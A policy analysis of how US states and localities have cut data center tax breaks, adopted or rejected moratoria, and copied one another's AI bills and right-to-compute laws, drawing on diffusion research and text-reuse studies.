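States spent years using tax breaks to compete for data centers. Bahar and Wright cite figures of at least 35 states with incentives for data center construction and nearly $20 billion in cumulative subsidies. Later counts of states are slightly higher, ranging from 36 in Hong's *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (2026) to 38 or more elsewhere. Washington State introduced a sales tax exemption for rural counties in 2010 and extended it to the Seattle area in 2022. Michigan created its exemptions only in 2024.

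These breaks may have had little influence on where the largest data centers went. Brookings puts state incentives at about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale facilities, which companies such as Amazon and Google build for their own use. The share is 62 percent in counties with colocation facilities, whose owners rent space to other companies. The breaks may therefore matter most for colocation facilities, which bring the fewest jobs.

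Minnesota was among the first to retreat. In 2025 it ended the sales tax exemption on electricity for its largest data centers and added a fee, PBS reports. More states followed in 2026:

- Ohio stopped considering new applications for its exemption after May, while it studied the effects of data center growth, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026).
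- Illinois paused its incentives on July 1, and Arizona began a three-year pause the same day, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState.
- Virginia's legislature approved a tax on data centers' electricity use that should raise up to $600 million a year. Both chambers in Pennsylvania separately passed a repeal, as Schiller (2026), in *Ohio has bipartisan models for changing course on data center tax breaks*, describes.
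- Maine barred data centers from state tax incentives, although its governor vetoed a statewide moratorium.
- Washington ended its break on replacement equipment. Governor Bob Ferguson has since proposed ending the last exemption for new data centers, according to Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*.

By June, about two dozen of the 38 states with data center tax incentives were considering cutting them, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026).

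A ban next door would encourage a state that wants data centers to stay open, but competition can lead the same state to cut its tax breaks when its rivals cut theirs. It may offer a break mainly because they do, so once they withdraw theirs, it can do the same with less risk of losing projects. Shipan and Volden's antismoking study found a similar pattern, with cities less likely to adopt restrictions when many people nearby lived in cities without them.

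Some direct evidence suggests that the cuts are spreading in this way. Schiller, who works for the advocacy group Policy Matters Ohio, cites other states' cuts as models and as proof that ending a break does not mark a state as closed for business. Ohio's development director, Lydia Mihalik, has played down the exemption's importance to developers' future decisions. Learning about the breaks' costs probably contributed too. Palakovich Carr, a legislator seeking to end such breaks, said that costs had started near expectations and then kept growing in "many other states", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are On the Chopping Block*.

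But the states also faced the same pressures. Electricity bills were rising, and the tax exemptions cost far more than planned as data centers grew. Ohio's cost $1.6 billion instead of a projected $136 million, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*, which describes other states as following Ohio. The dates only partly fit that account, because Illinois Governor JB Pritzker called for a two-year pause in February, three months before Ohio acted. Ohio may still have influenced his method, since he paused the incentives by executive action after the legislature failed to agree on a bill, as Ohio's governor had done weeks earlier. Georgia's legislature passed a two-year pause even before Minnesota's cut, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 (Fortune, 2026).

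### Do blocked projects move next door?

A project that disappears from one county may have moved, stalled or been canceled. Only a move puts new pressure on neighboring counties, and it is the hardest of these outcomes to document.

Several withdrawals look more like delays. In May 2026, Prologis withdrew a rezoning request for 312 acres in Washington Township, Michigan, and planned to wait for the township's data center ordinance before reapplying (Lada, 2026). A developer in Apex, North Carolina, also withdrew but might return if the town changes its zoning to allow data centers, according to *Data center developer pulls back from Apex for now* (Bae, 2026). In Howell Township, Michigan, a developer withdrew a $1 billion project after the township adopted a six-month moratorium. A spokesperson would not tell Planet Detroit (2025) whether the developer planned to return. Planning commissions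 had also opposed that project, so the moratorium may not have been the deciding factor.

The Philadelphia suburbs offer a possible case of relocation. Developer Brian O'Neill withdrew a plan for a 2-million-square-foot data center at a former steel mill in the Conshohocken area in fall 2025, according to MONTCO.Today's *The Data Center Tug-of-War in Conshohocken Continues* (2026). WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia* reports that a developer named O'Neill, apparently the same one, also sought approval for a campus in nearby Upper Merion, which the board denied. However, the first plan failed because of a zoning denial and a legal problem with the property sale, rather than a ban, and O'Neill may have wanted both sites from the start.

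National data don't settle the question. By October 2026, developers had started building 16 percent of the 110 projects that Miklian found in counties with early restrictions, compared with 47 percent of other projects. But developers had announced 86 of the 110 that year, so they had had little time to start building them. Adjusting for announcement date and size reduced the gap to 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero.

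Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects. They canceled ten before the restriction and six in the same month, so the restriction clearly came first in only eight cases. Even for those eight, Miklian does not track whether the developer built elsewhere. Many restrictions also give existing projects no reason to move. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications in March 2026 but let two projects already in permitting continue under the old rules.

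To show that a blocked project relocated, researchers would need to follow the same developer and, if possible, the same customer to a new site, and show that the new site wasn't already under consideration. This is difficult because many proposals are speculative. Depp notes that Texas had about 1,800 projects waiting for grid connections, with a combined demand more than five times the state's record peak. If a county bans a project that nobody was going to build, the ban doesn't move any development to neighboring counties.

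### Threats to leave and pauses to bargain

Opponents of moratoria usually treat relocation as a near certainty. Depp argues that demand for computing persists after a ban, so the facility "simply goes elsewhere" and takes its tax base with it. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for data center developers, was more cautious, telling S&P Global that broad moratoria create uncertainty that can push projects toward places with more predictable rules. Both arguments are plausible, but neither Depp nor Montejo cites a documented case of a project that moved because of a local ban.

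The argument also implies that a developer's threat to leave can backfire. Officials who want the project may back down, but Miklian points out that residents who oppose it would count its departure as a success. If the project does move, the next county has a reason to adopt a ban too, as in the first version of the five-county example, and its officials have that reason as soon as they believe the project is coming.

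Supporters of pauses reply that the extra time can produce better terms. Council members in Montgomery County, Maryland, wanted studies of the effects on electricity rates and the Potomac River before they wrote permanent rules. After a consultant warned that it was unprepared, Springfield Township, Michigan, adopted its moratorium days before officials met an interested developer. In a release quoted by Government Technology, the township's supervisor said the pause meant planning "from a position of strength". Even in Hill County, Texas, the county judge called the short-lived moratorium a success and thought the checklist that replaced it was on firmer legal ground, according to Route Fifty's *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit* (2026).

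A pause gives a county leverage only if the developer would rather wait than leave. Prologis's plan to wait for Washington Township's ordinance shows that some will. A site with scarce grid capacity should give a county more leverage than ordinary farmland, which a developer can find elsewhere. Leverage should also grow when neighbors pause, because the developer then has fewer alternatives. Counties that want data centers on good terms may therefore copy a neighbor's pause even though they would never copy its ban. Nobody seems to have tested this yet by comparing the taxes, infrastructure payments and noise limits that developers accepted in counties with and without a pause.

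## Why have few local moratoria become statewide bans?

By June 2026, fourteen states had considered a statewide data center moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute. New York is the only state known to have imposed one, through a governor's order narrower than the bill its legislature had passed. State officials answer to places that want data centers as well as places that don't. Local restrictions can also reduce the demand for a state law, because the people who cared most already have restrictions where they live.

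### Snowballs and pressure valves

*Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden 2006) describes two opposite effects that local laws can have on the chances of a state law on the same subject. In a snowball effect, each local law makes a state law more likely. Legislators can see that the policy is popular and workable, and restaurant owners who must enforce a local smoking rule may want their competitors in the next town to face it too. In a pressure valve effect, each local law makes a state law less likely, because satisfied activists turn to other matters and legislators conclude that the problem is solved.

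They tested both ideas with an event history model of three types of state antismoking law from 1975 to 2000. The laws restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and sales of loose cigarettes, which are easier for children to buy than full packs. The main explanatory variable is the share of a state's population living in cities that already had the restriction. The model also accounts for neighboring states' laws, the strength of health and tobacco lobbies, smoking rates, and the ideology of the state government.

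On average, the local share made no clear difference. That is what we would expect if the two effects roughly cancel out, so Shipan and Volden let the effect vary with the professionalism of the legislature. They used an index that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher where legislators have better pay, more staff and longer sessions. Their estimates give:

$$\text{change in log odds of a state law} = (-4.54 + 14.03\,P) \times \Delta L$$

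Here $P$ is the professionalism score and $\Delta L$ is the rise in the share of people covered by local laws. If that share rises by 10 percentage points, the odds of a state law fall by about 27 percent in a state with a score of 0.1, but rise by about 28 percent in a state with a score of 0.5, about the level of Michigan. The two effects cancel out at a score of 0.32. Shipan and Volden estimate that the pressure valve effect was stronger in just over half of the states and the snowball effect in only a few. Neither was clearly stronger in the rest.

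A repeat of the analysis for restaurant laws used legislators' salaries in place of the index. In a state that paid its legislators nothing, the annual chance of a state law fell from 4 percent with no local restrictions to close to zero when local restrictions covered half the population. In a state that paid $70,000 (in 2000 dollars), the same increase in coverage raised the chance from less than 2 percent to more than 16 percent.

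Strong state-level advocates can also help local victories lead to a statewide law, although the evidence for this is thinner. The effect is clear only for the law on cigarette sales outside full packs. A 10-point rise in local coverage lowered the odds of a state adopting that law by 56 percent where health groups were not among the state's 20 most influential lobbies, but raised them by about 16 percent where health groups were in the top ten.

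The snowball result could partly reflect a change in public opinion that moved cities and the state together. The pressure valve result could reflect where activists chose to work. Shipan and Volden note that antismoking activists often worked locally because the tobacco industry resisted them least there. If activists turned to cities after their state legislature had blocked them, those states would have many local laws and little state action even if the local laws relieved no pressure. The controls for tobacco lobbying reduce this problem, but they rely on snapshots from the 1990s.

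### How well this fits 2026

The two legislatures that passed moratorium bills in 2026, New York's and Maine's, are near opposite ends of the scale of professionalism. New York's legislators earn $142,000 a year, the most in the country, while Maine's legislature is part-time with low pay. Michigan, which Shipan and Volden use as an example of a state where local laws should snowball, had dozens of local moratoria or proposals by April, but its statewide bills had not moved past introduction by June 8. This isn't strong evidence against their theory, because even in the best case for restaurant laws, a state had only about a one-in-six chance of acting in a given year.

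The number of local moratoria is also a poor guide to which states considered a statewide ban. Of the seven states with the most entries in Bommarito's April inventory, only Michigan and Georgia are among the Rockefeller Institute's fourteen states. Ohio, which had the most entries, is not, nor are North Carolina, Iowa, Indiana and Washington. Five of the fourteen (Maine, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Wisconsin) had no adopted local moratorium in that inventory, though the Institute says that Bangor, Maine, had enacted one.

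This pattern could arise if local restrictions acted as a pressure valve, with Ohio's townships protecting themselves and not pressing their legislators to act. But local wins did not satisfy Ohio's campaigners, who also began collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment that would bypass the legislature. Pennsylvania better fits another of Shipan and Volden's suggestions, which they did not test, that localities with limited power over a problem may need the state's help to solve it. Pennsylvania's courts bar local moratoria, so residents who want a pause have to ask the state for one.

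Shipan and Volden also expect a snowball effect when one place's policy has large effects on others. Data centers seem to meet that condition, because electricity costs can spread across a grid. However, they measure local action by the share of the population it covers, and many moratoria are in rural counties and townships that may have few voters even when added together.

Most of the fourteen bills had only been introduced, which can take only one legislator. They differed in scope. Virginia's would have applied to data centers of 1 megawatt or more, while those in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin started at 100 megawatts. New Hampshire's pause would have lasted a year and Vermont's until 2030. The bills in Georgia, Michigan and South Carolina would have stopped local governments from approving data centers. Bartow County, Georgia, which welcomes data centers for their tax revenue,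 could no longer have approved them. A county's own moratorium doesn't restrict its neighbors, so they have less reason to oppose it.

### Maine's veto

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide pause on large data centers, approving LD 307 on April 14, 2026, but the governor rejected it. The bill would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centers of at least 20 megawatts until November 1, 2027 (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*, 2026). It would also have created a state council to study the economic opportunities and the risks to electricity customers, the grid and the environment.

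Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed the moratorium bill, LD 307, on April 24 because of a data center planned for the site of a closed paper mill in Jay, a town that had struggled to replace the lost jobs. Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed one that exempted Jay. She wrote that planning for large data centers "should commence without delay" (Maine Governor's Office, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). Five days after the veto, the House voted 72–65 for the bill, far short of the two-thirds needed to override it (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*).

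A snowball effect from local moratoria can't explain how LD 307 got so far, since Maine had so few of them. The bill's failure is easier to explain, because Jay expected to gain from a data center, and Shipan and Volden predict that communities that benefit from the existing arrangement will resist a statewide rule. Under local control, Jay could allow a data center even if Bangor refused one. A statewide ban without exceptions would have overruled Jay, and exempting Jay might have led other towns to ask for exemptions too.

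### New York's bill and Executive Order 62

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Sponsors had introduced this version only that Monday. WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the bill combined several earlier ones and that Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called it a compromise with advocates who wanted a three-year ban.

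Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62 on July 14 instead of signing the bill. Her staff described the order as the fastest way to act while she kept negotiating with the legislature, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). The table compares the two measures, drawing on publications by the law firms Mintz (2026) for the bill, and Foley & Lardner (2026) and Phillips Lytle (2026) for the order.

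| | Legislature's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 20 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts or more |
| What stops | Permits for new large data centers | State environmental permits only |
| Length | One year | Up to one year in the press release; no deadline in the order's text |
| Projects under way | Exempt if construction has begun by the effective date | Incomplete state applications are on hold |
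| Existing data centers | New duties on energy efficiency, labor and benefits for host communities | No comparable duties |
| Electricity and water | Separate rate classes for large data centers | Studies of grid effects and water withdrawals |

The higher threshold makes little difference to the best-known proposals. The Rockefeller Institute describes five in the state, in Lysander, Tonawanda, Massena, Ilion and Albany, and all would be above either limit, since the smallest is 180 megawatts. The order also lets a project go ahead if it needs only zoning and building permits, which may matter more because it leaves towns some freedom to accept a data center. But few of the largest projects are likely to avoid the pause this way, since a site like Massena's, with 316 planned diesel generators, would normally need a state air permit.

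The bill would pause permits for one year but give the state about 18 months to report on data centers and recommend rules, so permits could resume before officials knew what the study had found. The order avoids this, at least on paper, by tying the pause to a statewide environmental review. Assembly member Kelles welcomed that link in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, while noting other differences between the order and the bill. If the review has no deadline, the pause could last much longer than the year Hochul announced.

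The bill was still pending. It would impose lasting duties on data centers, whereas a later governor could revoke the order. *Gonzalez renews data center bill push* (2026) reports that the bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, was still campaigning for it on November 10. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was on its way to Hochul on December 2, six months after it passed.

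### Did local action move New York?

In the debate over New York's plan to slow data centers, Democrats said they had heard from local governments and residents who felt overwhelmed, and argued that the state had to step in (Roy, 2026, *Legislature moves ahead on plan to slow data centers*). Lysander, near Syracuse, had adopted a six-month moratorium in May at a meeting attended by more than 350 residents. On June 1, St. Lawrence County passed a resolution urging its towns to consider moratoria of their own.

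But the pressure on legislators came from data center projects at least as much as from local laws. On June 3, hundreds of people attended a meeting in Tonawanda about a 300-megawatt proposal, and some asked for a state moratorium. Their Assembly member, Bill Conrad, responded that he would cosponsor one. This could have happened even if no other town had adopted a pause. Proposals were also arriving all over the state. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that nearly 12 gigawatts of data center projects were waiting for grid connections in May, more than 8 of which had joined the queue in 2025. A surge that large could have led to both the local moratoria and the state bill.

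Before the vote, Hochul suggested that decisions about data centers were better left to local governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban*. Her initial argument fits the idea that local restrictions relieve pressure for a statewide ban. Republicans in the Assembly also accused Democrats of taking control away from localities. St. Lawrence County's resolution, which affirmed local authority over siting, shows why this argument has some appeal even among critics of data centers.

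Organized opposition was also stronger in Albany than in most towns. Construction unions, usually allies of the Democrats, tried to block the bill and warned that data centers would go to other states and stay there. An industry can also lobby one governor more easily than it can send lobbyists to hundreds of township meetings. Shipan and Volden observed that tobacco companies, too, seemed to have more influence at higher levels of government.

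Hochul issued her order less than four months before she faced reelection, and Axios suggested that it could become a model for other Democratic governors. There is no clear sign that another state had copied it by early December. In the smoking study, a law in one neighboring state raised the odds of adoption by 59 percent for a state with four neighbors. For Vermont, which has three, the same estimate implies an increase of about 86 percent, which would raise a 4 percent annual chance of adoption to only about 7 percent. Many legislatures had also finished their sessions by July, so 2027 will be a better test of whether other states follow New York.

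### States that restrain their localities

Local restrictions can also provoke a state into passing a law that overrides them. Shipan and Volden did not study what causes this because too few states had preempted local smoking rules. For data centers, the clearest example is West Virginia's House Bill 2014, which became law in April 2025. It prevents counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise and lighting rules to certain large data centers and to the private power grids that serve them.

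West Virginia acted before most local data center moratoria existed, so its law was probably a bid for investment rather than a reaction to a wave of bans. The law gives the host county only 30 percent of the property tax from these data centers and sends most of the rest to the state. It therefore weakens a county's main reason for wanting a data center while removing its power to refuse one. Preemption also removes a local outlet for opposition, so residents who object have to take their complaint to the legislature.

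In Texas, the dispute is over whether counties, which generally lack zoning power, have the authority to impose a moratorium. The lawsuit over Hill County's moratorium ended before any court decided this. The legislature could settle the question either way when it meets in January 2027.

Several states have overridden local limits on solar farms. In January 2023, Illinois passed a law that forbids counties from banning commercial wind and solar farms or setting stricter standards than the state's. That November, Michigan passed a law that lets developers of large solar projects seek approval from a state commission when local rules are stricter than the state's. Both states had clean electricity goals, and county restrictions made those goals harder to reach. In these cases, local action led to a state law, but the law limited local restrictions.

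The same could happen with data centers in states that count on them for growth, but it is less likely where voters blame data centers for higher electricity bills. A state's willingness to override its localities seems to depend on what it wants built. In 2026 some Michigan legislators wanted to stop localities from approving data centers, less than three years after the state had limited local power to refuse solar farms.

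### The Dutch national limit

The Netherlands had a local pause on new data centers before it had a national restriction, but the national rule covered only very large sites. In July 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped allowing new data centers because of pressure on land and the electricity grid. The pause lasted about a year, and both municipalities then confined growth to selected areas. In February 2022, the national government stopped municipalities from approving new hyperscale data centers, defined as sites of more than 10 hectares with a power connection of at least 70 megawatts. It made exceptions for two areas in the north that already had such facilities, and later made the restriction permanent.

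Going by the dates, local restrictions could have influenced the national rule, but the dispute that led to it began elsewhere. In December 2021, the local council in Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, approved Meta's plan to build a very large data center on farmland. National politicians objected to the land and renewable electricity it would use. The government stepped in two months after the council's approval, so national intervention followed a local approval rather than a local restriction. Meta abandoned the project later in 2022.

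Amsterdam's pause could still have contributed to the national limit by pushing developers into the countryside, but this is hard to establish because Google and Microsoft had built large data centers in the north before 2019. The national government used the same type of temporary planning order as the two municipalities, but Dutch law provides that order for general use, so this is weak evidence that the government copied them. The local pause probably helped make data centers a political issue, but it does not seem to have caused the national limit.

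### A moratorium bill in Congress

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a bill that would impose a federal moratorium on new AI data centers until the country had national safeguards (Ryan, 2026, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). Congress has not passed it.

The bill predated both Maine's vote and New York's order, so its sponsors had no state moratorium to copy. They did have dozens of local ones, and a coalition led by Food & Water Watch had been calling for a national halt since December. Shipan and Volden expect policies to move up to the national level where active national groups build on local and state successes. That condition was partly met, but a national pause would face, on a much larger scale, the objection that stopped Maine's bill, because every member of Congress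 from a place like Jay would have a reason to vote against it. Some Republicans, including Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, have also called for limits on data centers, but a politician can support local limits without wanting the federal government to decide for every county.

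## Do state AI bills copy one another?

Most state AI bills do not appear to copy long passages. In the largest comparison of their wording, at most 25 of 1,804 bills closely matched one of three well-known templates. Legislators probably borrow ideas and definitions more often, but that borrowing is harder to trace.

Comparing texts to detect copying works better for AI bills than for data center moratoria. A county's moratorium may be a single page of standard legal language, but an AI bill usually has to define new terms and set out new duties, so a long passage shared by two AI bills is less likely to be a coincidence.

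### How researchers measure copied text

Suppose bills in two states contain these invented clauses about deployers, the businesses that use an AI system:

- A deployer shall notify each consumer before using an automated system to make a consequential decision.
- A deployer shall notify a consumer in writing before using an automated tool to make a consequential decision.

A typical comparison has five steps:

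1. Clean the text. Software strips out line numbers, page headers and boilerplate such as "Be it enacted by", which appears in thousands of unrelated bills.
2. Split the text into short word sequences and look for bills that share some. The first clause has 14 overlapping three-word sequences, and seven of them also occur in the second. This step narrows the search, since a detailed comparison of every possible pair of bills would take too much computing.
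3. Align the passages. An algorithm lines up the clauses so that matching words fall in the same order, while allowing for substitutions and gaps. Here 14 words match, two words differ ("each" and "a", "system" and "tool"), and the first clause has a two-word gap where the second has "in writing".
4. Score the overlap. With 2 points for each match and a penalty of 1 point for each substitution or skipped word, the score is 28 − 2 − 2 = 24. The longest run that matches exactly, "to make a consequential decision", would score only 10.
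5. Set a threshold. If it is too low, the results fill up with coincidences. If it is too high, they leave out copies that somebody edited.

Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, used an alignment algorithm that biologists had developed for genetic sequences. They applied it to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, comparing each bill with the 500 most similar to it. Instead of deleting boilerplate, they lowered the score of any match made up of common legislative language:

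$$S^* = S \times (1 - c)$$

Here $S$ is the original score and $c$ is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the vocabulary of this match and that of 1,000 randomly chosen matches. If $c$ were 0.25 for the invented clauses, their score would fall from 24 to 18. A stock phrase with the same original score and a $c$ of 0.75 would fall to 6.

Linder and colleagues checked the scores against tables that group bills on the same policy, compiled by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a nonpartisan organization that assists legislatures. Only 6 percent of the cross-state pairs in their sample came from the same table, but pairs that scored above 100 were very likely to. Over the whole range of thresholds, alignment identified same-table pairs slightly better than a simple comparison of vocabulary did. Two other checks supported the method. States shared about 46 percent more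 text if one had a record of adopting policies after the other, and the closest matches tended to come from sponsors with similar ideologies.

In these checks, a high score was a reliable sign of similar policy, but it doesn't show that one legislator copied another. A low score is much weaker evidence of different policy, because the method missed nearly all pairs with the same policy at thresholds high enough to be reliable.

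This is partly because legislators can copy an idea in new words. For example, "Before software decides whether to hire or lend, the company that runs it has to warn the person affected" imposes much the same duty as the first invented clause but would score only 2. Stock legal formulas such as "does not create a private right of action" cause the opposite error, because they can raise the score of bills that did not copy one another. A common legal form may similarly explain part of the match between the DeKalb and Troup moratoria.

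### Two studies of AI bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of AI bills. Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility and the American Civil Liberties Union published it in January 2026. It covers 1,564 state bills and 240 federal ones on AI and automated decisions, all introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, and compares them with three model bills, which are templates for legislators to introduce. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. Another reportedly came from Workday, which sells human resources software. The third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which promotes pro-business model bills to state legislators.

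They split each template into sentences and searched the bills for close matches to every sentence of at least ten words. A sentence matched if it was at least 80 percent similar, measured by the insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if it matched at least ten sentences.

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
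| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The clearest case is the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the Lawyers' Committee template almost sentence by sentence but leaves out the section on data security. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill was explicitly based on the template. The 11 other matches are in Congress, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Washington State.

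A match doesn't show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its template in December 2023, yet four of the matching bills date from that year. The template's drafters may have borrowed from those bills, or the template and the bills may both have used an older text. The study also used the latest version of each bill, so some bills may have gained the language through later amendments.

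The results also depend on the study's ten-sentence threshold. Reporters at The Record, a news site, had already found similarities between Workday's template and six state bills. The study confirmed most of these and added one from Oklahoma, but Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the threshold.

The April 2026 conference paper *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* seems at first to reach a different conclusion. It analyzes more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025, and its abstract says that copying between states is rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state is common. The paper probably grew out of Eunji Emily Kim's 2025 dissertation, which covers the same years and a similar number of bills. IGCC's profile *Eunji Emily Kim* mentions plans to turn the dissertation's chapters into articles.

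Kim's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, distinguishes four patterns. Legislators reintroduce their own state's bills in later sessions, and they file duplicates within a session. Bills in different states also converge on similar rhetoric. The fourth pattern, reuse of another state's text in a later session, is limited, though it is the one we would most expect if legislatures waited to see how a bill fared elsewhere before copying it. Kim concludes that similar wording often reflects institutional routine and symbolic signaling rather than direct diffusion.

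The two studies don't conflict. Pham and colleagues traced how far three templates had spread, and did not compare every state bill with every other. They found 25 matches, only about 1.4 percent of the bills. Some of these may be the repetition within a state that Kim describes, since Illinois accounts for three of the nine Workday matches. A bill that borrowed only a definition would also fall short of the ten matching sentences needed to count as a match, so Pham and colleagues would miss most of the cross-state copying that Kim reports.

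Rates like 1.4 percent also depend on which bills are in the sample. More than 500 of the 1,804 bills concern task forces, and a template on algorithmic discrimination would not suit them. It might be fairer to count only the 319 bills on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems. If all 21 matches with the Lawyers' Committee and Workday templates were in that group, they would make up nearly 7 percent of it. Langehennig and Roney (2026) used a different selection rule and identified 3,124 state AI bills, a quarter of them purely procedural.

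Copying a definition can still have large effects. For example, the definition of a "consequential decision" can determine whether a law covers a landlord's screening software. If several states use the same definition, a company can work out once which of its products fall under it, even if the states impose different duties.

### Who carries text between states

Legislators can exchange drafts directly. Connecticut Senator James Maroney helped organize a multistate working group of AI lawmakers, with support from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research and advocacy organization. Maroney also sponsored SB 2, the Connecticut bill that fell below the Brown study's threshold. Colorado's 2024 law closely resembles that bill. Workday vice president Chandler Morse told Axios that the company had "deemed some state lawmakers a 'shadow Congress' on AI".

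Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Axios that companies were increasingly helping legislators write what become model bills. When states copy these from one another, he said, "company compliance isn't too difficult". A company may therefore prefer one rule it helped write, adopted by 20 states, to 20 different rules, even if it would rather have no rule at all.

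Publicity may limit this kind of influence. Matches with Workday's template fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, and Pham and colleagues suggest press coverage and advocates' opposition may have contributed. The 2025 figure covers only three and a half months, but many legislatures introduce most of their bills early in the year, so the decline is probably real.

A two-year press investigation described by the Center for Public Integrity found copycat bills in every state. Political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez told the investigation's reporters that ALEC, which also supplies model bills, approaches legislators when they are first elected and builds lasting relationships with them. NCSL is more neutral. It keeps databases of bills from all the states, which make it easier to find an example but don't favor a particular text.

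Copying is easier to see in state education departments' AI guidance for schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico and found that 78 percent of the documents cite TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, and that some reproduce its model guidance almost word for word. Wisconsin labels some of its material as "borrowed from" Washington State. Departments may copy more freely than legislatures because guidance isn't binding and doesn't need a majority vote.

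Coordination among legislators may also have increased since the two text studies ended. In July 2026, Illinois enacted an AI safety law that the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes as the third in "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set" of state laws.

### A template against restrictions

Some model bills aim to prevent restrictions on AI. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law on April 17, 2025, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025). Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025) requires any government restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to strict scrutiny, the most demanding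 test that American courts apply to laws limiting fundamental rights. A data center developer might invoke the law against a local moratorium, but a court would have to decide whether it covers limits on construction.

Montana seems to have passed its *Right to Compute Act* partly as a reaction against restrictions proposed elsewhere. In the act's preamble, the Montana Legislature objects that federal and state governments "increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions" on computing. The sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, told Pluribus News, in *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, that there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation" and that Montana had gone the opposite way. A search for text shared between bills would not detect this kind of influence.

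The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank whose board includes Zolnikov. ALEC adopted its own model on August 11, 2025, nearly four months after the law, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. The R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* calls the model essentially identical to Montana's legislation, so in this case ALEC copied the state. ALEC may also have drawn its general AI template of August 2024 from a state law, since one of the template's four matches is a bill from Utah, which had passed an AI law that March.

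New Hampshire's HB 1124, introduced for the 2026 session, has clear textual links to Montana's law. The findings in both begin with rights to "acquire, possess, and protect property", as shown in Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-202. Legislative findings* (2025) and the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026). That phrase alone is weak evidence of copying, because both states' constitutions contain nearly the same words. Better evidence is that both texts then state that these property rights, together with free expression, "also embody" a fundamental right to computing. The New Hampshire drafters replaced references to Montana's constitution with references to New Hampshire's and added a right to privacy.

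ALEC says that HB 1124 builds on its model, but Pluribus News reported that New Hampshire legislators had already introduced a similar measure around the time Montana acted. New Hampshire Representative Keith Ammon also congratulated Zolnikov in the press release announcing Montana's law. The bill could therefore have come from direct contact between legislators, without ALEC. HB 1124 went to further study after Senate action in May 2026 and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

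Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that legislators in Ohio and South Dakota have considered similar bills. The headline overstates the spread. While HB 1124 was pending, ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* said New Hampshire would be only the second state to enact such a law. There is no clear sign that another state has enacted one since.

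At its 2026 annual meeting, ALEC also approved a statement of principles that opposes bans and moratoria on data centers. The statement gives legislators language that addresses one of the main complaints behind the moratoria, by saying that households and other businesses should not have to pay for the electricity demand that data centers create.

### Which legislatures copy

Legislators with less time and staff seem to rely more on templates. *Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) examines which states enacted ALEC's model bills. In a summary for LSE (2014), Hertel-Fernandez reports that in 1995 the bills were more likely to become law in states with more conservative legislators and in states where more legislators saw business as a key constituency. States that spent less on their legislatures, or whose legislators spent less time on policy, also enacted more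 of them. Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that one year of data can't rule out other differences between these states as the explanation.

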